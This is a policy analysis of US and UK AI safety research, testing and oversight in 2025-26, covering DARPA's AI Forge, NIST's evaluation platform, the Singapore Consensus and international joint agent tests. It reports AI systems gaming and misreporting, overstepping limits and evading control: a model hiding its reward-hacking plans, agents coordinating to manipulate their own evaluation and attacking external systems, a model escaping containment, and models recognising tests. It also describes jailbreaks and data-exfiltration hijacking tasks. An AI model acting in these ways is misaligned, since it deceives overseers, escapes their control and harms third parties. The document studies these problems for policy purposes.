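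The second half of that experiment is the difficult part. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American military, complains in *AI Forge* (2026) that many current methods show only that some feature of the input mattered, not which internal mechanism caused the decision or how that mechanism will behave under stress.

Breaking Defense, a trade publication, remarked that the same unpredictability arguably also makes AI hard to trust when the stakes are lower, as a Marine Corps field manual had warned. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House wrote that the United States "must aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces", though it added that this use should be secure and reliable. It did not tell the armed forces to wait for the research.

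### AI Forge

AI Forge is the programme that the White House asked DARPA to lead. DARPA developed it with the US centre and NSF, which funds much of the basic research at American universities. In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA published the research agenda in June, eleven months after the plan.

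Alignment researchers would recognise much of the agenda. It has 15 challenges, five each on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. One of the control challenges is about models with the wrong goal, either because developers specified it badly or because the model learned something that worked in training but fails in a new situation. DARPA wants models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high.

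Another challenge is to build sandboxes on the assumption that the agent inside may be untrustworthy, because its learned goals may differ from its operator's. Checking every action in advance would be too slow, so researchers might require prior approval only for high-stakes actions and check the others afterwards. The UK institute's accident the following month, when its test agents attacked real targets on the internet, illustrates why this matters.

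DARPA also wants evaluations that still work on agents that can notice they are being tested, and tests for deception and for goals that drift over time. In its announcement, NSF described the long-term purpose of the control research as "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". Lutnick had left loss of control off his list of risks for the US centre in June 2025, but a year later the centre was helping to sponsor research on it.

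The agenda is still military. DARPA describes AI systems that act in life-or-death situations faster than people can supervise them, and it wants controls that don't get in the way of the mission. Some systems keep learning from new data after deployment, which gives an enemy a way to corrupt them. DARPA holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks and asks researchers to solve the security problems. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, lists 13 government sponsors in *About AI Forge*, and 11 of them are defence or intelligence bodies.

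Research of this kind may put AI into weapons sooner, but the methods are not specific to weapons. A technique for finding out why an agent took a series of actions should work on a company's coding assistant too. Teams are also supposed to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so civilian researchers could use them.

Universities are interested in AI Forge. DARPA first issued a request for information, and its *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses. Each university could send only one, with the approval of a provost or similar official, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers.

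The selection process is slow for a programme that advertises "fast-paced" projects. A university submits a five-page abstract on a single challenge. A governing council picks some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners, who must then negotiate a contract. Each project lasts 12 months. In August 2026 the website listed no active projects or published outcomes. Some first-round contracts may have been under negotiation since then, but there is no sign that any award has been announced.

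The UK's Alignment Project makes a useful comparison, because the British government launched it a week after Trump's plan.

| | Alignment Project (UK) | AI Forge (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 July 2025 | Recommended 23 July 2025 |
| Who can apply | Researchers in many countries | US universities and military academies |
| Applications | More than 800, from 466 institutions | One per university in each round |
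| Largest project | £1 million | $1.5 million in the first round, about £1.15 million |
| Awards | 60, in February 2026 | None announced by early December 2026 |

The funding limit for the American projects would be slightly higher, and it excludes computing costs, which teams estimate separately. But a university can put forward only one group per round, even if it has several strong alignment groups. National laboratories can't take part, even though the Energy Department's laboratories have some of the government's best AI researchers. DARPA's programme guide doesn't give a total budget, so outsiders can't tell how many projects it intends to fund.

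DARPA has at least kept its promise to revise the agenda about every six months. By late November, GovSignals' website *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed nine challenges for a second round. It also listed a fourth research area, "AI assurance", which includes checking scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise. One of the new control challenges concerns AI that carries out research and experiments autonomously. This is close to the danger Apollo Research had urged NIST to address, that companies would use AI to automate their own AI research.

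### The missing strategy and hackathon

The White House also recommended that a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan prioritize interpretability, control and robustness. Work on the strategic plan had started before the Action Plan, and officials asked for public comments in April 2025. *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, says the strategic plan would cover the next three to five years. There is no sign that the White House has published it.

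In September 2025, Kratsios and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, sent agency heads a memo on research priorities. It listed the interpretability, controllability and steerability of AI systems, along with their robustness and security (Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025)). A memo from the budget director may influence spending more than a strategy would. But this one also listed new AI designs and better performance, and it covered nuclear energy and space exploration.

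The proposed hackathon would have let American academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, security holes and "use control". Breaking Defense compared it with "Hack the Pentagon", a competition in which the Defense Department invites outsiders to attack its systems harmlessly and report what they find. Five government bodies were supposed to coordinate the hackathon, but it doesn't seem to have taken place.

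The closest match is a competition that CAISI ran with Gray Swan, an AI security company, and the UK institute. Participants invented new attacks on AI agents, so it covered the security part of the recommendation. DARPA is also holding hackathons within a separate programme called CLARA, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. They compare the work of teams that DARPA already funds and don't invite outsiders to test the government's models.

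### Evaluations and NIST's new testing platform

The administration has delivered most on evaluation, though it's hard to know how much of that is due to the plan. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) matched the US centre's tests of general ability, weapons-related skills, Chinese models and agent security to particular items in the plan. But the centre had been testing models before the plan was published in July 2025, and Lutnick had already told it to continue. On its careers page, CAISSI counts seventeen tasks from the plan and describes them as still relevant under its new name.

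The plan may have mattered more as protection for testing work. In it, Trump's White House endorsed evaluating frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, only weeks after the word "Safety" was dropped from the US centre's title. The White House also suggested that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. It set no deadline for this and named no agency, but the suggestion is the closest the plan comes to giving test results legal consequences.

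The Wilson Center says the US centre has a working evaluation programme, rather than a single report, but found no public evidence of how agencies use the results when they buy AI or protect infrastructure. The plan also chose the US centre to lead the testing of frontier models with their developers. Less than a year later, Trump gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models the new classified scheme covers.

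On 27 July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that tests models on data their developers have never seen. Contributors give NIST a suitable dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST keeps the data on its own isolated system so that nobody can train a model on the answers. It runs each model on the data and publishes the score, with a measure of uncertainty, on a public leaderboard.

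The first three tasks all involve analysing images, and NIST's *AITE Overview* lists their subjects:

- controlling quantum dots, which are tiny structures that could form part of a quantum computer
- checking variants in human genomes
- recognising events in images relevant to public safety

AITE is still very small, having opened with three tests and results from one model, according to NIST's road map (2026). During the first of four phases, NIST will accept only a "very limited number" of additional tests and models while it works out its procedures. It hopes eventually to run hundreds of tasks automatically but has set no dates, because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many people take part. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reported that testing would begin that summer.

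Defense One (2026) described the platform as focused on "safety analysis", which is misleading because NIST's own documents are about measuring performance. A model's score on genome images does not measure whether it would help a terrorist or deceive its operator. A different NIST division, not the US centre, runs AITE. The road map does not mention the Action Plan, although the platform fits the plan's recommendation to improve the science of measuring AI.

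The design could still be useful for safety because anyone may propose a dataset and a task. A researcher could offer hidden questions about dangerous chemistry or a test of dishonesty. NIST would have to accept the proposal, and in the early phases it will favour tests that are easy to add and likely to have an impact. AITE also shows that NIST has no general objection to publishing results for named models. NIST announced the leaderboard in the same summer that officials stopped the US centre from publishing its reviews.

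Elsewhere, the money has mostly gone into using AI rather than making it safer. NSF has funded places to try out AI in agriculture, transport, disaster response and wireless systems, roughly as the White House recommended. It has also announced a $400 million network of laboratories that researchers can program and run remotely, with $380 million of that coming from NSF itself. In January, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) had put the programme at up to $100 million.

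The Energy Department, which the White House named alongside NSF for testbeds, is making large awards through its Genesis Mission. Five went to the University of Wisconsin–Madison for projects on subjects from fusion to critical minerals (UW–Madison News' *5 projects at UW–Madison aimed at transforming science and energy with AI* (2026)). This research uses AI but does not study whether AI is safe. Still, the awards show that agencies could find substantial money for parts of the plan without waiting for a strategy.

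### Biosecurity and incident response

The biosecurity items matter because they don't depend on an AI company's safeguards. Someone can get instructions for making a virus from a model, but may still need a laboratory to synthesise the DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can check who the customer is and compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. These checks work even if the customer's instructions came from an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

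The White House wanted every institution with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screen orders and customers properly. It asked for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", meaning the supplier's own word. It also asked the White House science office to set up a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, so that a customer refused by one supplier could not just go to another.

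Neither had publicly happened by late August 2026, according to the Wilson Center. Federal life-sciences grants still came with a 2024 framework under which recipients use suppliers that attest to screening, an arrangement the White House had said was inadequate. The Wilson Center allows that some work may be secret, but suppliers and universities would have to know about a rule to follow it. The House science committee approved a bill in 2025 that would have NIST support technical standards for screening.

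This gap is more worrying than the missing hackathon. The UK institute and the US centre were already testing how readily models help with sensitive biology. These tests help governments understand the danger, but one of the simplest physical barriers still depends on suppliers keeping their promises.

On incidents, the White House asked NIST and the US centre to work with industry on standards and equipment for emergency teams, mostly with AI failures that disrupt critical services in mind. The guidance that the centre wrote with the NSA and CISA in October 2026 instead covers agents that break their operator's controls during training or testing. It meets only part of the recommendation, but probably the more valuable part for anyone worried about loss of control.

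### What in the plan weakens oversight

Trump's advisers also wanted less regulation, and several recommendations conflicted with the safety items. One was for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. A 2020 law required NIST to write the framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to identify and reduce the risks of their AI systems. The change would not affect tests for weapons or hacking, but it would matter to people worried about social harms. Misinformation is also hard to separate from security when models can persuade voters with false claims.

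The White House also encouraged developers to release open-weight models, but left the decision to them. It argued that such models help small businesses and academic research, and that American ones could become the world's standard. The point about research has some merit, because interpretability researchers need access to a model's parameters. But open-weight releases can't be undone, which gives a government that promotes them more reason to test the models first, and the White House did not make testing a condition.

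The plan's pressure on state laws is more serious. The White House budget office was to make sure that agencies considered a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money, and limited the funding if those rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state laws interfered with its work. The White House also said the federal government should not stop states from passing "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation, which left federal officials to decide which laws were prudent.

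The administration carried out this part quickly. In September 2025, the science office asked businesses and the public which federal rules were holding AI back. In December, Trump signed an order that set up a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge and tied it to federal grants. By January 2026, the Justice Department had a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. In March, the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state AI laws.

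In January, AI Forge had only just held its workshop. The research moved more slowly partly because a department can assign lawyers faster than it can choose and fund research teams. But the deregulatory items also got presidential orders and staff, while the research got a memo and an agenda, which suggests that the safety items had lower priority. In early 2026, the federal government would have been better prepared to sue a state for requiring evaluations than to supply the science needed to conduct them.

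### How safety advocates and critics responded

The plan was better for AI safety than Vance's speech in Paris had suggested it would be. ARI, which had welcomed the US centre's survival under a new name, found six areas in which the plan would increase oversight and reduce risks. It put interpretability first and said the plan called for "major investment" in it. That description was generous, since the White House had not mentioned a sum.

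The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, liked the plan's deregulation but thought it left serious gaps. AEI's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), published five days after the plan, lists interpretability as one of them and quotes Anthropic's admission that people mostly treat AI models as a "black box". The complaint is slightly unfair, because the White House plan has a section on this problem. But the slow start of AI Forge supports the complaint if it means that the problem needed more active federal involvement than a few recommendations.

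CNAS (2025) warned in November that expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies, and that their voluntary sharing of information with the government would probably not be enough. According to the report's appendix on the US centre's funding, the plan gave the centre seventeen tasks, but Congress did not increase its annual $10 million. The centre was also expected to recruit leading AI researchers on that budget.

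Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that by the plan's first anniversary, its emphasis on national security looked "prescient" because models had become much better at hacking and working autonomously. But they also thought the White House had departed from the plan in responding to the new dangers and had left markets uncertain. The Wilson Center suggested that Congress provide lasting authority and money where presidential action falls short, and require regular public reports on each of the plan's 103 recommendations.

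## What did the Singapore Consensus settle, and do governments still work together on testing?

The Singapore Consensus lists the technical problems in AI safety that more than a hundred researchers, company employees and officials thought most needed work. It did not bind any government or provide funding. Governments still cooperate on testing through a ten-member network that includes the United States, but the network's last published joint test dates from July 2025, and the US centre did not take part.

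### How the participants agreed on a text

On 26 April 2025, ten weeks after Kyle renamed the UK institute, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to set priorities for safety research. The organisers published the result on 8 May, less than four weeks before Lutnick renamed the US institute. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes itself as a "living document" that remains open to comments.

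The full paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), lists everyone who contributed. The planning committee had eight members, including Bengio, Tegmark, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Three contributors came from the UK institute, and others came from its counterparts in Japan, South Korea, France and the European Union.

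Many Americans took part, but they came from companies, universities and nonprofits. The only American government office on the list is New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation.

The committee wrote a draft based on the *International AI Safety Report* and on existing research agendas, including those of the UK institute, NIST, OpenAI and Anthropic. It sent the draft to all participants, who commented over several rounds, in writing and in person. The organisers then tried to record the points of "broad consensus". Contributors spoke "in their individual capacities", so an official's name on the list does not mean their government agreed.

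### The three areas of research

The Singapore Consensus arranges the problems in layers, so that a later safeguard might catch what an earlier one missed. It calls for developers to assess a system's risks, build it to be trustworthy, and keep control of it after release.

Tests used in risk assessment can miss harmful abilities. After one model's release, researchers discovered that it would give bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. The Singapore Consensus called for more efficient ways to find such abilities and acknowledged that current tests could not rule out any given harmful ability.

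The Singapore Consensus also calls for double-blind testing, in which the evaluator can't access the model's parameters and the developer can't see which tests the evaluator runs. This would protect the developer from theft and make it harder for the developer to prepare the model for the tests. Engineers know that such systems are possible, but they still have to work out how much access each kind of test needs.

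A third problem is to estimate how likely a method of control is to work. A group at MIT has studied chains of oversight, where a weak system supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. If a chain had three links and each held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 73 per cent of the time. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

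The first problem in building trustworthy systems is telling a model what to do. One model looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them. A user can also break a harmful task into steps that each look harmless, so a model that judges one request at a time may help with all of them. When people disagree, developers have to decide whose wishes a model should follow. The participants called this "fundamentally unsolvable", but suggested borrowing from voting and other accepted ways of settling disputes.

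Control after release includes watching for actions that undermine human oversight, and supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors. It also covers a system's surroundings, such as other AI systems and the public services that have to cope when something goes wrong.

The UK's Alignment Project and the American AI Forge later paid or invited researchers to study most of these problems. The committee had taken much of its material from the UK institute and NIST, so a similar list could have reached the funders without the Consensus. The overlap therefore does not show that either government followed it.

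### Why rivals might share safety research

Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share information about aviation safety, because a crash frightens passengers away from both. The Singapore Consensus argues that AI companies and countries are in a similar position. Its examples of "areas of mutual interest" include risk thresholds, standards for managing risk, and ways to verify that others are keeping their promises. A government that discovers that a new model could help criminals anywhere in the world may gain by warning its rivals, who could then help contain the danger.

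The participants conceded that the owner of a method for drawing out more of a model's dangerous abilities might reasonably keep it secret. Testers may need such a method, but it is also useful to someone who wants those abilities.

The argument for sharing is weaker for control research than for accident reports. A company that can reliably control its agents can sell them for riskier and more profitable work, and an army can use them in combat. DARPA is funding AI Forge partly for that reason. Control research gives its owner an advantage, so an American agency may not want to share it with China. The case for sharing thresholds and warnings is stronger because they don't make anybody's product more useful.

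### The 2026 edition

The Singaporean hosts held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with people from 13 countries. The contributors included employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, none of which had appeared on the 2025 list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, because misuse and malfunctions had increased despite attempts to prevent them. The new area includes patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which is one of the American plan's unfinished items.

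The new edition expresses more concern about loss of control. The 2025 edition said that AI's ability to undermine human control was growing but was still insufficient for people to lose it. A year later, the new edition called such abilities and behaviour "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". For example, Apollo Research had found that a Claude model remarked on being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence of its alignment.

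Several of the new priorities follow from this. One is checking the AI systems that developers increasingly use to supervise other AI. Others are keeping a model's written reasoning honest and readable, and developing hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a commitment without revealing their secrets. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring people can interrupt it. Leading AI developers contributed their practices to the report.

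### What agreement among scientists proves

The hosts called the first edition "a significant international milestone" in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for the OECD's website. People who think the work continued under new names can point out that Chinese and American researchers at competing companies agreed on an agenda that includes loss of control in the same months that governments were dropping "safety" from official names.

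The Singapore Consensus was never state policy. Casper and colleagues describe it as "not a policy document" and hope only that it "can inform research funding". Their summary gives no example of a grant that resulted from it. People from ARIA and the philanthropic fund Schmidt Sciences attended the 2025 meeting, and both organisations backed the Alignment Project, which opened twelve weeks after the Consensus appeared. This overlap does not show that the Consensus influenced the funding.

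The reply is mostly right. A hundred people who work on AI safety would probably agree that it needs research whether or not their governments were losing interest, so their agreement is weak evidence about governments. They could also endorse every item on the agenda while being pessimistic about governments. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute contributed to the 2025 text at about the same time as his institute was arguing that light regulation and companies racing each other made the world extremely unsafe.

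The participants didn't agree on how large the danger is, either. The 2025 text quotes the *International AI Safety Report*, which found that some experts considered a loss of control within several years implausible and others considered it likely. The 2026 text says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. It argues that better research won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use it and somebody holds them to account.

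The Consensus is evidence of Singapore's interest, since the country's government convened both meetings and its officials helped write both texts. Britain sent three employees, a small sign of continued interest.

Governments have given more formal support to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio's review of the evidence. The 2025 Consensus describes it as "backed by 33 governments", and the 2026 one as backed by 29 "national governments". The number may be lower because the two documents counted different things. Backing the report does not commit a government to act on it. The report's 2026 edition covers the growing ability of some models to recognise tests and behave differently in them.

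### The network of institutes changes its name

The network of safety institutes is better evidence of whether governments still work together, because its members are government bodies that have to spend their own time on it. They come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit, and promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" in their founding statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

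A year later, after a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members also dropped "safety" from the group's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the pace of AI development and the members' long-term priorities. Britain became the network's coordinator.

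The US centre hosted the San Diego meeting, although Lutnick's remit for the centre left out the network. The centre's stated reasons for taking part still fit that remit well. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also credits the centre, under its current name, with founding the network in 2024, when the centre had a different name.

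### Three joint tests

The members published three joint tests before the name changed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did, based on the test reports.

| Date | Led by | What they tested | American part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks | Co-led; ran a test in 14 languages |
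| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan; UK for hacking | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Comments on the hacking analysis |
| July 2025 | Singapore; UK for hacking | Data leaks, fraud and hacking by AI agents | None |

The United States therefore went from joint leader to absentee in eight months. Most of this decline happened before Lutnick renamed the institute in June. By February 2025, when the institute's director left and news reports predicted mass dismissals, the Americans were already contributing so little that *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report on the second test, does not list them among the participants on its cover.

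For the second test, the members translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points, and models sometimes gave part of the harmful instructions along with a warning. Another model scored the answers, and people checked its scores, disagreeing most often in Japanese, on 18.9 per cent of answers.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third test, which was about agents. For the part on fraud and leaks, the members collected 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools and translated them from English into eight other languages. Most tasks came from existing tests of agents. The members adapted some from chatbot tests by changing questions about how to do something into instructions to do it.

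Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were hijacking attacks, which paired an innocent request with a hidden instruction to send out private data. In the last kind, the agent could leak sensitive information without anyone intending it. For instance, the user might ask it to post some tweets from a file when one of them contained a password.

Singapore ran two unnamed models on the tasks, and people graded the results. Averaged across the languages, the larger, closed model passed about 46 per cent of the time and the smaller, open-weight model about 23 per cent. In the previous test, which used ordinary conversation, the best results were about 99 per cent. Overall, the models were only slightly safer in English than in the other languages, and the smaller model was no safer in English.

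The pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or couldn't work the tools. In English, the agents made mistakes in carrying out about 30 per cent of innocent tasks. Each model had only one run in each language, so a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. Some agents noticed that the situation was simulated, including one that helped to create a false identity while advising the user to use such simulations responsibly.

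The members cared more about the method than the scores. Their most useful finding was that two other models, marking the same runs as people, disagreed with them in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the model and language. The models were usually too lenient, and they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Testers use models as markers because people are slow and expensive, but these results suggest that testers can't yet rely on models alone to mark agents.

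### Who runs the tests?

Members divided the work very unevenly. Singapore and Britain led part of every exercise, and the members that led also ran the models. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud and phishing for the third, but Singapore ran them and designed the marking. The automatic markers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to spot mistakes in Kiswahili but had little control over the markers.

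The network has not given all ten governments the ability to test a model themselves. If Singapore or Britain stopped contributing, much of the joint testing would have nobody to run it. However, the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and Canada may have chosen its smaller role.

Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise published by October 2026. Smaller groups have continued to test together. The Korean and Singaporean institutes tested whether agents leak data in customer service and office work, according to Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. In July 2026, the US centre and the UK institute jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3.

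### From joint tests to joint guidance

As a group, the members now mostly write about how to test. After San Diego they published a list of practices they agreed on and questions they had not settled, such as how much evaluators should reveal about tests of dangerous abilities. They met again in Seoul in July 2026 and finished their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). (The initials are the network's own.)

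The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can mark. It advises them to decide what they want to measure before choosing a test, try different prompts to get the model's best performance, and compare the automatic marks with human ones on a sample of answers. The joint tests had shown that this last check was necessary.

The guidance leaves out attacks on safeguards, studies of human uplift and most of the problems specific to testing agents. It also leaves out propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way rather than whether it can. These tests matter most for loss of control. The members say they may cover such subjects later, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as the next subject.

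The United States influenced this work more than its absence from the third test suggests. The members based their guidance mainly on the US centre's draft, AI 800-2. Lutnick had told the centre to work for American dominance of international standards, and supplying the first draft is an effective way to do that. Sharing the draft is also cooperation, and the draft is competent and usable by evaluators elsewhere.

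### Washington and the UK institute's early access

The UK institute needs early access to unreleased models from the Americans, and guidance can't replace that. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government review new models before the UK institute tested them, "because they're American companies", Stan (2026) reported on 25 September in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

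The Trump administration soon dropped its request that developers not share new models with the institute before release, according to a *Telegraph* story of 11 October relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The UK institute's December results on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 also suggest that it kept its access. But the episode showed that even a request from the US government can make a developer's voluntary agreement with the UK government worth much less.

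Other governments have been looking for firmer arrangements. On 22 September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 for a "Manchester Compact" that includes independent checks. On 13 October, two days after the *Telegraph*'s story, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership in which their institutes will share information about frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026)). The institutes can pool staff and methods, but American companies own most of the closed frontier models they would want to test early.

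## Can government testing hold back an unsafe model?

Neither the UK institute nor the US centre can hold back an unsafe model. Their testers can warn the developer and the government, but the developer decides whether to release the model. One developer has reportedly fixed weaknesses that British testers found, and the Trump administration has restricted models by other means. But there seems to be no public case of a company cancelling or postponing a launch because of a British or American government test.

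The pessimists can therefore accept that much of the work survived and still think they were right about what mattered. They had hoped governments would hold back unsafe models, but tests and grants only produce knowledge. A government could double its testing staff and still have no way to stop a company from releasing a model that failed every test.

### What happens after a bad result

Suppose British testers find that an unreleased model will explain how to make a nerve agent. They tell the developer, which can retrain the model or strengthen its filters and ask them to test it again. They can also tell ministers. The institute works with Britain's national security agencies to prepare for new threats, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But if the developer thinks the danger is small and wants to launch anyway, the institute can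 only try to persuade it not to.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that companies will disclose their incidents, or that anyone will act when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Existing British laws mostly apply once a system is in use, so they burden its users more than its designers.

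Some developers were refusing the UK institute access to their models before it dropped "Safety" from its name. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some had not let the institute test their models before release, although companies had agreed to this at the Bletchley summit. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee wanted the next government to name them. In September 2026, when the White House wanted to see American models first, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in the Commons about a *Financial Times* story that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. The institute later published results from a pre-release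 Anthropic model, so the refusals did not last, but it had no legal power to end them.

In the July 2026 accident, which AISI made public a week later, the institute's staff could quickly stop the agents attacking real targets because they were running those agents themselves. They had no authority over copies of the same models running anywhere else.

### What tests have changed so far

The public record contains a handful of cases in which a government test came before some change in a model's safeguards or availability.

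| Case | What followed | Did the test cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| British testers found weaknesses in an unreleased model that could have helped someone make biological weapons | The developer reportedly fixed them before launch | Probably |
| British testers broke one model's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes | A model released six months later held out for over seven hours | Unclear, because developers also improve safeguards on their own |
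| British testers found in April 2026 that Mythos was much better at hacking than earlier models | Ministers warned British businesses | Partly, but the warning did not restrict the model |
| The US centre tested an Anthropic model in June 2026 | The Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models days later | Doubtful, because the centre's evaluations seem to have had little influence |
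| No known test | OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request in June 2026 | No public evidence of a link |

The biological weapons case is the best evidence that testing makes models safer, because before releasing the model to the public, the developer fixed the specific weaknesses the testers had found. The evidence would be stronger if the developer had published what it changed and whether its own staff had already noticed the problem. Eastern Eye, a British Asian newspaper, reports that the institute's findings are helping developers strengthen their safeguards, but it does not link any fix to a specific test.

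The UK institute found that Mythos was substantially better at attacking computers than any model it had tested before, as techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) recounts. The result soon led two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), to warn business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, on 15 April 2026. They wrote that new models could find weaknesses in computer systems, work that once required rare expertise. Ministers couldn't keep such models from existing, but they could give potential victims time to improve their defences, which reduces risk even though it restrains no developer.

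Testing may also have delayed some launches without the public knowing. The UK institute shared its findings mainly in private until December 2025, and a company that postponed a launch because of them would have little reason to announce it. The lack of a public case is therefore weaker evidence against testing than it first appears. Pessimists can still argue that a government shouldn't depend on a company's willingness to listen, even if tests sometimes influence companies.

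### The September 2026 pact

On 29 September 2026, the same day as his "super intelligence" order, Trump announced a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), he had just met executives including Elon Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. He said the heads of the biggest American technology and AI companies had signed it.

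The companies promised to have internal controls that make their models behave as intended, and to fix problems promptly. They are also supposed to have outside auditors check that these controls work and that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This wording deals with loss of control, which Trump had a practical reason to address because several companies' agents had recently attacked systems they were not supposed to touch.

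Trump called the pact "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it has no stated penalty for a company that breaks it. Companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. Trump also promised a board to oversee the safety of AI tools but did not say who would sit on it.

Nearly six weeks later, on 8 November, the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor what Trump had called "tremendous self-policing". The White House pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that he had commissioned from his council of science advisers. It did not say that either would check whether companies were keeping their promises. The US centre would be an obvious choice, since it already tests models from several of the companies,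 but no public account gives it that job. It also has no agreement with Meta, whose chief executive attended the meeting.

Self-policing works only if a company notices what its models are doing, so a company could sign the pact in good faith and still miss a serious breach. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face reported the break-in, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026).

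Companies sometimes restrain themselves. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most powerful models after one escaped containment and its kill switch failed. But under the pact, the company also decides whether to resume. Rishi Sunak, who created the UK institute, told The Star in May that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", but the pact comes close to allowing that.

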